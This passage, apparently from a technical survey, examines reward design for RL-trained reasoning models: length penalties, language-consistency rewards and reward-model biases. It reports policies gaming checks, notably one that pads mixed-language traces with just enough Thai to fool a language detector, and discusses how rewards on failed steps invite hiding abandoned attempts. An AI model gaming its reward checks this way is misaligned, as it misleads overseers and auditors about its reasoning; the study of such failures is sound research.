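Their fix, Dr. GRPO, also removes this division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but accuracy stays the same.

Later work suggests that the length bias is modest in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that correct and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to an update, so their opposite effects on length largely offset each other. It also finds a stronger bias in GSPO, which weighs whole sequences instead of single tokens. Because the bias depends on the loss, a developer measuring the effect of a length penalty has to compare against a run with the same loss and no penalty.

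### A diluted baseline and a mismatch with difficulty

Peng and colleagues trace the damage from the basic charge to two faults. Let s be the solve rate, meaning the share of correct answers in the group, and let L̄ be the average length of the correct answers. Before the division by the standard deviation, a correct answer of length L has the advantage

$$A = (1 - s) - \gamma\,(L - s\bar{L})$$

The formula compares L with sL̄, although the fair comparison would be with L̄. The baseline sL̄ is smaller because wrong answers add nothing to the length term but still count in the average. Peng and colleagues call this the *dilution of the length baseline*.

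Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. The long answer's advantage is 0.075, whereas a comparison with L̄ would give 0.45. The short answer's advantage also falls by 0.375, from 1.05 to 0.675. Dilution therefore lowers the advantage of long and short correct answers by the same amount, and the reduction is largest on questions whose correct answers are long. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a correct answer's advantage becomes negative. Three of six answers are correct, with rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the length penalty, and the advantage of the longest one drops from 1 to −0.17.

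The other fault is that a fixed γ penalises answers to hard problems most, because those problems tend to need long traces. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a short derivation of why a fixed penalty per token lowers accuracy. If accuracy rises with length and then levels off, a policy that maximises accuracy minus λL stops where one more token adds λ to its accuracy. For any positive λ, that point comes before accuracy peaks. The loss may be negligible when λ is small, but the derivation omits GRPO's normalisation, which can magnify a small penalty.

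The repair by Peng and colleagues, called DDCA, computes separate advantages for correctness and length:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta A_i^{\text{len}}, \qquad A_i^{\text{len}} = s\left(r_i^{\text{len}} - \text{mean of } r^{\text{len}} \text{ over the other correct answers}\right)$$

A^acc is an answer's correctness score, 1 or 0, minus the average score of the other answers. DDCA computes r^len by measuring how many standard deviations an answer's length is from the mean length of the correct answers, then scaling the result to a number between 0 and 1. Wrong answers have no length term. The factor s weakens the length penalty on hard questions.

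In the example of four correct answers, DDCA gives the long one −0.49β. Peng and colleagues tried values of β from 0.2 to 0.5, so the long answer gets between −0.10 and −0.25 instead of −1.73. But DDCA still measures length in standard deviations, so the long answer would get the same −0.49β if it had 2,001 tokens instead of 8,000. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) presents it, a formula by Arora and Zanette has the same property.

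Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on competition problems. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of tokens. The last column averages the results of four mathematics tests.

| Model and training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before | 81.2; 1,683 | 21.9; 12,158 | 65.0; 6,612 |
| No length charge | 85.1; 1,921 | 25.0; 11,202 | 68.1; 6,061 |
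| Basic charge with GRPO | 76.1; 421 | 23.3; 10,160 | 64.6; 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0; 1,211 | 26.5; 9,616 | 68.5; 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR, before | 86.9; 1,700 | 31.1; 8,301 | 72.5; 4,522 |
| No length charge | 87.2; 1,424 | 30.8; 7,994 | 72.5; 4,182 |
| Basic charge with GRPO | 77.2; 224 | 27.5; 6,437 | 68.3; 2,981 |
| DDCA | 86.9; 672 | 29.8; 6,109 | 72.2; 3,095 |

DDCA keeps nearly all the accuracy of training without a length penalty and uses about a fifth to a quarter fewer tokens. The basic length penalty saves slightly more tokens but lowers accuracy by about four points on average.

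The losses on individual tests fit the two faults less well than the averages suggest. If a fixed penalty were too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, the basic penalty should lower accuracy most on AIME. Instead, it lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where accuracy was 9 to 10 points below that of training without a penalty and answers shrank to a few hundred tokens. The cancellation of γ plausibly explains this, since easy questions produce the most groups in which every answer is correct.

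Removing the parts of DDCA one at a time also gave mixed results. Replacing the factor s with a fixed penalty reduced accuracy on AIME from 26.5% to 21.9%, which is consistent with the mismatch argument. Including wrong answers in the length comparison reduced accuracy to 25.4%, and the traces grew from 9,616 to 11,111 tokens. They should have become shorter if the main effect of dilution were to penalise length too heavily. AIME has only 30 problems, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem.

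### Scaling the charge by the solve rate

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, leave most answers alone. Their penalty starts only in a buffer zone of B tokens below the maximum length M. Within it, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{L - (M - B)}{B}$$

The penalty's weight, λ, is usually 1. Pardinas and colleagues keep λ = 1 for wrong answers but set λ = s, the share of correct answers in the group, for correct ones. A correct answer halfway into the buffer then loses only 0.06 if it is the only correct answer among eight. If the whole group is correct, s is 1 and the answer loses 0.5, the same as in the usual version. The 8,000-token answer in the first example would lose nothing if the buffer began above 8,000 tokens.

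A 15-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, code, puzzles and other tasks, with either the fixed or the scaled penalty and everything else the same. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Before | Fixed penalty | Scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3; 16,600 | 71.7; 11,100 | 78.3; 11,300 |
| GPQA | 68.8; 10,500 | 68.9; 4,500 | 69.8; 5,800 |
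| MMLU-Pro | 76.4; 3,500 | 75.6; 1,500 | 77.3; 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4; 14,900 | 67.7; 7,000 | 70.8; 7,400 |

The model with the scaled penalty was more accurate on all four tests than the model with the fixed penalty, and it used between 2% and about 28% more tokens. On the AIME problems that the fixed-penalty model rarely solved, the scaled penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22% and made the traces longer.

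Pardinas and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 divide AIME traces into steps. The trained model used about as many steps as the original but about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct answers. If the division into steps is reliable, the policy shortened its wording and kept the structure of its arguments, which is about the best result to hope for from a length penalty. But like the other experiments on length penalties here, this one scored final answers and not the validity of the arguments, so a policy that moved from Text A to Text C would count as more efficient.

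### Rewarding length only where it helps

Scaling by the solve rate assumes that hard questions benefit from more tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by drawing 64 answers to each question from Qwen3 models. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell for shorter and longer ones. On easier and harder questions, accuracy barely changed with length.

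A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a plain length penalty on both right and wrong answers wrote shorter traces at first. Its average length later rose again, mostly because its wrong answers grew longer. A plain reward for long traces did lengthen them, but the extra text became increasingly circular in the later stages.

Their own reward, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to favour long or short answers. It sorts the sampled answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward for answer i is

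$$R_i = y_i + d\,\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}}$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. Four correct answers always tie, so CARE gives the 8,000-token answer no penalty at all.

The table gives average accuracy and token count over four mathematics tests. ALP, by Xiang and colleagues, is another method that scales its length penalty by the solve rate.

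| Qwen3 model | Before | Answer-only GRPO | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 40.1; 11,586 | 41.2; 9,049 | 42.3; 9,862 | 43.8; 8,154 |
| 4B | 52.7; 11,078 | 54.8; 7,767 | 54.9; 7,389 | 57.4; 6,907 |
| 8B | 52.9; 11,200 | 58.6; 8,371 | 58.8; 8,292 | 59.6; 7,707 |

CARE has the best averages for every model size, but most of the reduction in tokens comes from answer-only training. On the 4B model, answer-only training alone cut 3,311 tokens, probably helped by its limit of 6,144 tokens per trace, and CARE cut another 860.

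When the shorter and longer halves of a group differ in accuracy, CARE can penalise a long correct answer or reward a long wrong one. Suppose a group has correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and a wrong one of 3,000. The shorter half is more accurate, so d is −1, and with L_max = 6,144 the longest correct answer gets an advantage of −0.45. In another group, answers of 1,000, 1,500 and 6,000 tokens are wrong and one of 5,000 is correct. The longer half is more accurate, so d is +1, and the wrong answer of 6,000 tokens gets an advantage of +0.27. Training therefore makes that wrong answer more likely.

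He and colleagues sample 16 answers per question, which makes such accidents less common but still possible. When the full group favoured a direction, a random eight of its answers favoured the same direction only about three quarters of the time.

In *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) reward length on all hard questions. They had noticed that models often give short wrong answers to the hardest ones, and they wanted to encourage exploration. Their method cut answer length by 12% and raised accuracy by 1.85% compared with GRPO. But when every answer to a question is wrong, the method by design rewards the longest ones, up to a cap. The finding by He and colleagues that length hardly matters on the hardest questions weakens the case for doing this.

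### Which tokens absorb the penalty

A negative advantage discourages the useful and useless tokens of an output alike, and may discourage the useful ones more. A token has high *entropy* when the model gave several continuations a substantial probability, for instance finishing a case or opening a new one. Pan and colleagues, in work on a method called DeCS, report that length penalties fall on informative high-entropy tokens in long correct traces. This is likely because an update barely changes the probability of a token that the model was already almost certain to write. The ​effect is a particular danger for elaborate reasoning, since case splits and withdrawn suppositions depend on choices between continuations.

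*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more selective penalty. It uses an efficient answer from the same group as a reference and, in a longer correct answer, adds a penalty only to high-entropy tokens beyond the reference's length. This protects a long proof whose important decisions come early, but not one that needs its decisive case split at token 7,000 when another correct answer took 2,000 tokens.

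### Shorter traces and failed steps

A good argument for penalising length is that long traces are wrong more often. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected traces from ten reasoning models on 300 competition problems in mathematics and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They compared 16 traces for the same question, so their results can't be explained by hard questions having both longer traces and more errors. For most models, the shorter traces were more often correct. The relation was clearest on hard mathematics and mixed on easier questions.

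Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for another property of the traces. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet represent each trace as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The share of steps in those attempts, the *failed-step fraction*, predicted errors better than length did, and its relation to errors was significant for all ten models on both sets of questions. When they sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random pick. Choosing the shortest answer improved accuracy less.

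They then took traces that had ended in wrong answers, removed the last abandoned attempt, and let the model continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 23.8% of the time, against 9.7% when the attempt stayed in, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved from 16.5% to 27.3%. So an abandoned attempt lowers accuracy even after the model has turned back from it, and the token count alone doesn't explain the effect.

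These results justify using length or failed steps to choose among answers when nobody knows which is correct. They give much less support to the basic length penalty, which applies only to answers that a program has already found to be correct. Predicting correctness from length adds nothing at that point. A correct trace may be long because the model had to recover from a bad start, and penalising its length also penalises the recovery.

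Training on short successes might still teach the policy to avoid dead ends. Work by He and colleagues offers some support, since their length penalty improved accuracy on many questions that the model had solved a quarter to half of the time. Feng and colleagues took all their measurements at test time, so they leave open how training would affect failed steps.

Rewarding a low failed-step fraction directly would invite reward hacking. A policy could lower the fraction by adding trivial successful steps, or by abandoning an attempt without showing it. The reward might also penalise proofs by contradiction, because they make an assumption in order to refute it, and a model that draws the graph might mark that as a failed attempt. Unlike counting tokens, counting failed steps requires a grader to read the trace, which conflicts with OpenAI's guideline. Selecting answers and pruning dead ends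 after training gives some of the benefit without using either measure in the reward.

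## Rewards for reasoning in a single language

A program can check which language a trace is in without judging the argument. DeepSeek added such a check when it trained the full R1, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, and mixing was especially common when the training questions came in several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

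DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning questions and other tasks. In its own comparison, the language reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer traces they can read.

This reward can penalise a valid proof. If half the words of Text A, a valid proof, were Chinese, its language reward would be 0.5, while Text C, an invalid argument entirely in English, would get 1. Both reach the right answer, which adds one point, so the proof would score 1.5 and the invalid argument 2. In a group containing only these two texts, GRPO would give the proof an advantage of −1 and the invalid argument +1.

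Real traces rarely mix languages so heavily. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese. R1 switched language in 27.1% of its answers and R1-Zero in 10.9%, but only 0.38% of R1's tokens and 0.82% of R1-Zero's were not in Chinese. A reward for the share of words in the target language discourages long foreign passages more than scattered words, which might explain why R1 switched more often but used fewer foreign tokens. But the training of the two models also differed in other ways, and Li and colleagues accessed both through an outside service, which is probably how R1's traces were corrupted in the illegibility study.

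When 0.38% of an output is in a foreign language, the reward falls by only 0.0038. As with small length penalties, the small size of the penalty doesn't protect an output when every answer in its group is correct. If 15 of 16 outputs are correct and entirely in Chinese, and the last is correct but contains a single English word, the last output gets an advantage of −3.87.

### The cake-sale problem

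Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, with GRPO on mathematics problems translated into German. They tested it on MMath500, a version of MATH-500 in six languages. When they rewarded only the answer, the model averaged 61.4% across the six languages, but it no longer kept to German on German questions. They then instructed the model to use the language of the question and changed the reward to

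$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

where the first term scores the answer and the second scores whether the output keeps to the language of the question. Consistency on German questions rose from 0% to 99.9%, and average accuracy fell to 52.0%.

In one of the German questions, a maths club holds a cake sale. It sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at $2 each and 35 brownies at $1 each. The baking cost $15, so the profit is $18 + $40 + $35 − $15 = $78.

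The model trained on answers alone works this out in English, keeping the German word "Kekse" for biscuits, and puts 78 in the box. It then adds a line giving the profit as 10, which doesn't affect a check that reads only the box. The model trained with the consistency reward writes in German throughout. It charges $2 for every three biscuits, which doubles the biscuit income to $36, and counts only half the cupcakes, which halves the cupcake income to $20. It ends with 91 − 15 = 76.

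The formula pays both solutions the same:

- Correct, in English: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Wrong, in German: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Scoring consistency by the share of German words would hardly change this, since the English solution has almost none.

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times. Six answers are correct and in English, one is wrong and in English, and one is wrong and in German. The six correct answers and the wrong German one each receive a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.38, while the wrong English answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then reinforces the wrong German answer as strongly as each correct English one. If all the correct answers are in English and all the wrong ones are in German, every answer receives 0.5 and the group contributes nothing to training.

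### Does writing in German cause the loss?

Huang and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to use one language impairs its reasoning. But the new reward both made the model write German and reduced the weight on accuracy to a half. They also trained a model with the instruction but without the consistency reward, and its average accuracy was 60.5%. That result is little evidence about the effect of forcing a model to use German, because the model ignored the instruction and its consistency on German questions stayed at 0%.

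When all the outputs in a group are in German, the halved weight has no effect, because the outputs differ only in accuracy and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as answer-only training. The formula distorts the advantages only in groups where the language varies, and these become rare as consistency approaches 100%.

The other models in the study allow a better test. The table shows how each did on the German questions.

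| Language of training problems | Added to answer-only training | German consistency | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Nothing | 96.2% | 50.9% |
| German | Nothing | 0.0% | 60.7% |
| German | Instruction | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| German | Instruction and reward | 99.9% | 49.3% |
| Chinese | Nothing | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Chinese | Instruction | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| Chinese | Instruction and reward | 98.9% | 45.5% |

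The four models that kept to German got between 42% and 51% right, compared with about 61% for the other three. One of the four had been trained on English problems with no language reward or instruction, and it did about as well as the model with the consistency reward. For the model trained on Chinese problems, the instruction alone changed its language and cut its accuracy by 19 points, although the reward was still for answers only. Adding the consistency reward raised accuracy slightly.

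Accuracy on English questions also suggests that the reward did not harm learning in general. With the instruction and reward, the model trained on German problems went from 62.8% to 62.4% on English questions, while its accuracy on Japanese questions fell from 60.1% to 41.6%.

The evidence for the causal claim is fairly good for this small model, and the Chinese run supports it better than the German one. But the results don't show that *mixing* languages helps. The cake-sale solution is in English with one German word, and the simplest explanation is that a three-billion-parameter model reasons better in English than in German. *LANG* (2026) reports a related result with the same ambiguity. Prompting another small Qwen model to keep to the language of the question raised its consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% and lowered its accuracy by 11.3%.

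### Mixing compared with English alone

Testing whether mixing helps requires comparing mixed traces with English ones as well. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Korean questions in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They trained two models to imitate traces in English, in Korean, or in English with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. Between 5% and 20% of the characters in the mixed traces were Korean.

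| Language of traces | Gemma-3-4B, maths | Gemma-3-4B, Korean culture | Kanana-1.5-8B, maths | Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 50.3 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Korean | 25.6 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 74.6 |

Mixed traces scored highest in three of these four comparisons, and Korean traces scored far lower in mathematics. Son and colleagues explain that models reasoning in English often mistranslate the question and drift away from its meaning, while mixed traces preserve the original terms. Each score comes from a single evaluation. The models also learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. The results still suggest that DeepSeek's formula, with Korean as the target language, would give a low score to a useful way of reasoning.

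Li and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese MATH-500 questions and got 90.6% of them right. When they blocked all English words as the model wrote, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant loss. On 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may also do harm by itself, because it forces the model away from the text it would otherwise have produced.

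They then tested individual language switches by intervening at one position in a trace and letting the model finish. They either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one where it could have continued in either language. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was right at about 81% of the 8,787 positions they used for training on MATH-500. It helped at 10% and hurt at 9%.

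They trained a small network, called a probe, on these results to use the model's internal activity to predict the effect of a switch. The probe then blocked switches that looked harmful and forced ones that looked helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the exam problems. These gains were small and varied widely between the five random divisions of the data, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points.

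The counts for individual switches are more useful for designing a reward. A fixed penalty for every switch would apply mostly to switches that don't affect the answer, and would treat helpful and harmful ones equally.

Answer-only training can also increase language mixing beyond the point where it helps. Li and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through such training. Mixed answers made up 25% of the total at first and scored higher than those in one language. After 1,200 steps, mixed answers scored lower, at 0.555 against 0.611 for the few still in one language, but their share kept growing and reached 100% by step 1,800.

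How well a model switches languages may matter more than how often. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages, a corpus they call CORE. A language model rated each trace that mixed languages for *accuracy* (whether the switched words had the right sense) and *fluency* (whether the switching sounded natural). Accurate switching was associated with correct answers, and fluent switching with wrong ones. Traces for Burmese questions, for example, often switched smoothly but used the wrong terms. The density of switches had no significant effect.

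Dense switching did go with wrong answers in a larger set of 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. In the statistical model, switching density had a coefficient of −0.10 on the log-odds of a correct answer, compared with +0.18 for accurate switching and −0.07 for fluent switching. Traces mainly in English had a coefficient of +0.43, so their odds of being correct were about 1.5 times those of traces mainly in the language of the question. These are associations, and a model may switch more often because it is already stuck. The fluency ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.45 with reference scores on another set of texts. Still, a reward that only counts switches can't separate accurate switches from inaccurate ones, and a reward for fluent switching could favour wrong answers.

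### Gaming the language detector

Some developers score language with an off-the-shelf detector that gives the whole response a single label. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy learned to fool such a detector in tests of M-Thinker. This method combines a language check with an LLM judge that rewards agreement between the trace and the model's own reasoning in English.

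One of their Thai problems is to find the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a finite decimal expansion. The trace switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line. It finds five suitable numbers among 1,005, which gives 1/201, and adds 1 and 201 as the problem requires to get 202. The detector labelled the response as Thai with a confidence of 0.9999995. The mathematics was right, but the reward for language was false because a Thai reader could hardly follow the response.

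A coarse detector wasn't enough to cause this. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method that adds 0.1 for a response in the target language, and its policy did not learn the same behaviour. They think the M-Thinker policy used English and Chinese to raise its score from the judge and inserted just enough Thai to pass the detector. M-Thinker competes with their own method, and they ran it under their own settings, so the original version may behave differently.

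Their replacement checks each line of the trace separately. A program removes the mathematics, labels the language of every remaining line, and calculates the share of lines in the target language. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{correct, with enough lines in the target language} \\ 1 & \text{correct, with too few} \\ 0.1 & \text{wrong} \\ 0 & \text{badly formatted or repetitive} \end{cases}$$

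"Enough" means 10% of lines at the start of training. Every 40 steps, if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses meet this threshold, the program raises it by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. This lets the policy move out of English gradually.

Under this formula, the correct English solution to the cake-sale problem would earn 1, and the wrong German solution would earn 0.1. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way and tested it on mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table gives averages over the five languages.

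| Training reward | Lines in target language | Correct | Correct, with at least 90% of lines in target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Bonus for the whole response | 98.2% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker | 93.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Line check with rising threshold | 97.6% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

Compared with answer-only training, the whole-response bonus lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and the line check lowered it by less than 2. Much of the loss therefore seems to depend on how training introduces the new language. The line-check model also started from English traces with 30% of the lines translated, while the others started from traces written in the target language, so the reward wasn't the only difference between them. A further test supports the gradual approach. When Wang and colleagues dropped the threshold and, from the start, gave a bonus proportional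 to the share of lines in the target language, the model changed language faster but was less accurate throughout training.

A policy could evade the line check by putting its English into one very long line. The longest lines did grow in most languages. In French, they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 under the whole-response bonus. But a separate language model found mixed language in only 0.7% to 1.6% of the longest lines.

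The new reward can still penalise a correct solution that mixes languages. If seven of eight answers earn 1.1 and the eighth earns 1 because too many of its lines are in English, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, points out that a language ratio for the whole trace can't reveal a passage in the middle that is in another language. It therefore labels each sentence's language by hand for its evaluation, in about 150 traces per condition.

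### Who needs to read the trace

The best argument for a language reward is that some people have to read the traces. A Thai student who can't read English can't check a solution in English, and Wang and colleagues argue that such a mismatch makes a model harder to understand and trust. Auditors who search traces for signs of misbehaviour could also easily miss an important sentence in a language they don't know.

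A developer could let the policy reason in any language and translate the traces afterwards. This should work for a trace in clear English, and an auditor can also use a multilingual language model. Translation would probably work less well for a jumbled trace like the Thai one, since the translator would have to guess the meaning and might turn a broken argument into a fluent one.

An argument written in the right language can still be unclear. The German cake-sale solution calls each group of three biscuits a "Doppelsatz" (double set), then multiplies by 2. A German reader can read every word and still wonder where the 2 came from.

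If only users need to read the text, the developer can check only the final answer's language, not the trace's. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical model, CURE-Med, whose reward gives a weight of 0.65 to correctness, 0.30 to the language of the final answer and 0.05 to format. If both are well formatted, a correct answer in the wrong language earns 0.70 and a wrong answer in the right language earns 0.35, so the formula ranks the correct answer higher.

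CURE-Med's check doesn't help an auditor who needs to read the trace. Helping that auditor requires a program that reads and scores the trace during training. On a strict reading, OpenAI's guideline against showing reasoning to automated graders would rule this out. A language check carries less of the risk behind that guideline than a content judge does, because hiding a plan to cheat doesn't improve a policy's score if the plan is already in the right language.

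## Reward models and judges that favour familiar wording

A developer can work out from a length or language formula which texts it will penalise. A reward model offers no such formula, because it learns its scores from examples. People or language models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. The usual method, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the two scores into a probability that the preferred response w beats the rejected response l:

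$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Training makes this probability as high as possible across all the pairs.

A reward model fitted with this formula learns to raise the score for any feature that tends to accompany preferred responses, whether or not the feature makes them better. Suppose one response in each pair contains a stock phrase such as "let's go step by step", and people preferred that response 70% of the time. A reward model that could recognise the phrase but not check the argument would fit the data best by adding 0.85 to the score for the phrase, because a difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% probability of being preferred. An invalid argument with the same phrase would get the same bonus. Recognising a phrase is much easier than checking a proof, so this risk is greatest on hard problems.

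A reward model may also inherit a preference for common wording, because developers usually build it from a language model that learned which words are common by learning to predict text.

### Word frequency in ten reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They compared the rewards with how often each word occurs in English. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher rewards to more common words.

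| Question | Without a control | Controlling for positive or negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The control matters because positive words may be more common in English and are also better answers to the first two questions. The control removes most of the effect for "best", but the effect remains for "worst" in eight models, which is better evidence that frequency itself raises the reward. Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the base model.

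The effect holds on average, but rare words can still score well. One model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012. The experiment used one-word answers, which contain no argument, so it doesn't show how much a rare word would lower a proof's score.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models' scores for 4,800 whole responses with how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. A reward model can therefore favour one language model's characteristic style and penalise another's. Because the measure subtracts what the language models have in common, it doesn't show whether reward models favour predictable text in general.

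### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a given language model. If the model assigns the text's T tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. Replacing one of them with a token of probability 0.01 raises the perplexity to 5.3.

A developer who wanted fluent traces could use −log PPL as a reward. The four ordinary tokens would get a reward of −0.69, and the version with the unusual word would get −1.67. Giving this reward a small weight does not protect unusual wording under GRPO, for the same reason that a small γ does not protect long traces from a length penalty.

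This reward depends somewhat on content, because a capable model gives a wrong number a low probability. But the reward is averaged over the whole text, so a single mistake lowers it only slightly. If one number in a 100-token argument is wrong and has a probability of 0.01, where the right number would have had 0.9, the mistake lowers the reward by 0.045. Wording that halves the probability of 20 tokens lowers it by 0.139, about three times as much. A policy could also raise the reward by repeating itself, since a sentence becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times.

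Earlier studies found that LLM judges favour text with low perplexity, even though they don't calculate perplexity when they compare answers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether this preference explains why judges also favour some languages over others. They took 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, paired each right answer with a wrong one, and told seven judges to ignore the language of the answers. When the question was in English, most judges still tended to prefer English answers, right or wrong.

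Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these values suggests that perplexity accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. When an English and a Chinese answer had equal perplexity, the judge still tended to prefer the English one. Accounting for language as well as perplexity improved the explanation most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

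Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in their perplexity measurements may understate perplexity's role. The answers in their study were also short, and the gaps in judging accuracy between languages were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering. Still, correcting for perplexity alone probably wouldn't stop a judge from marking down a proof because half of it is in Chinese.

### The KL penalty

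Many training runs contain another term that depends on how predictable the wording is. The *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler, charges the policy for departing from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the policy from before training. For each token, the charge is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

where π is the token's probability under the policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the policy now writes "whence" with a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 50 and log 50 is about 3.9, so the word costs 3.9β. With β = 0.001, one such word costs 0.004 and a hundred cost 0.39, which is substantial when a right answer earns 1.

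The KL penalty differs from a perplexity reward because its logarithm splits into two terms that are added to the reward. The first, β log π_ref, is −4.6β here and favours text that is likely under the reference model. The second, −β log π, is +0.7β and favours text that is unlikely under the policy itself. If a word has a probability of 0.01 under both models, the two terms cancel and the reward doesn't change. The penalty therefore lowers the reward only for words that the policy now uses more often than the reference model does, whether or not those words are rare. A word that the policy now uses less often slightly raises the reward when it appears, although the average penalty over all possible next tokens is never negative.

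The choice of reference model therefore matters for elaborate reasoning. If the reference model already writes nested proofs, the policy can keep writing them without penalty. If nesting first appears during training, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its old wording, just as it would if the policy had begun to write gibberish. The penalty is as large for a new, valid way of arguing as for equally improbable flattery.

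The original version of GRPO puts a related penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't magnify it. Christian and colleagues leave open how the penalty interacts with a reward model's preference for common words. Both could make the policy less likely to adopt a rare word that the reference model seldom uses.

### Rewrites that change the ranking

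A more direct test of a reward model is to change the wording but keep the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) did this with RewardBench, a standard benchmark that pairs a better response with a worse one for each prompt. It applied 28 kinds of rewrite, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, then measured how often ten leading reward models still scored the better response higher.

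Accuracy on the rewritten examples fell for reward models of every type and size, sometimes to below the 50% expected from guessing. In every mathematical pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been using the box as a sign of correctness.

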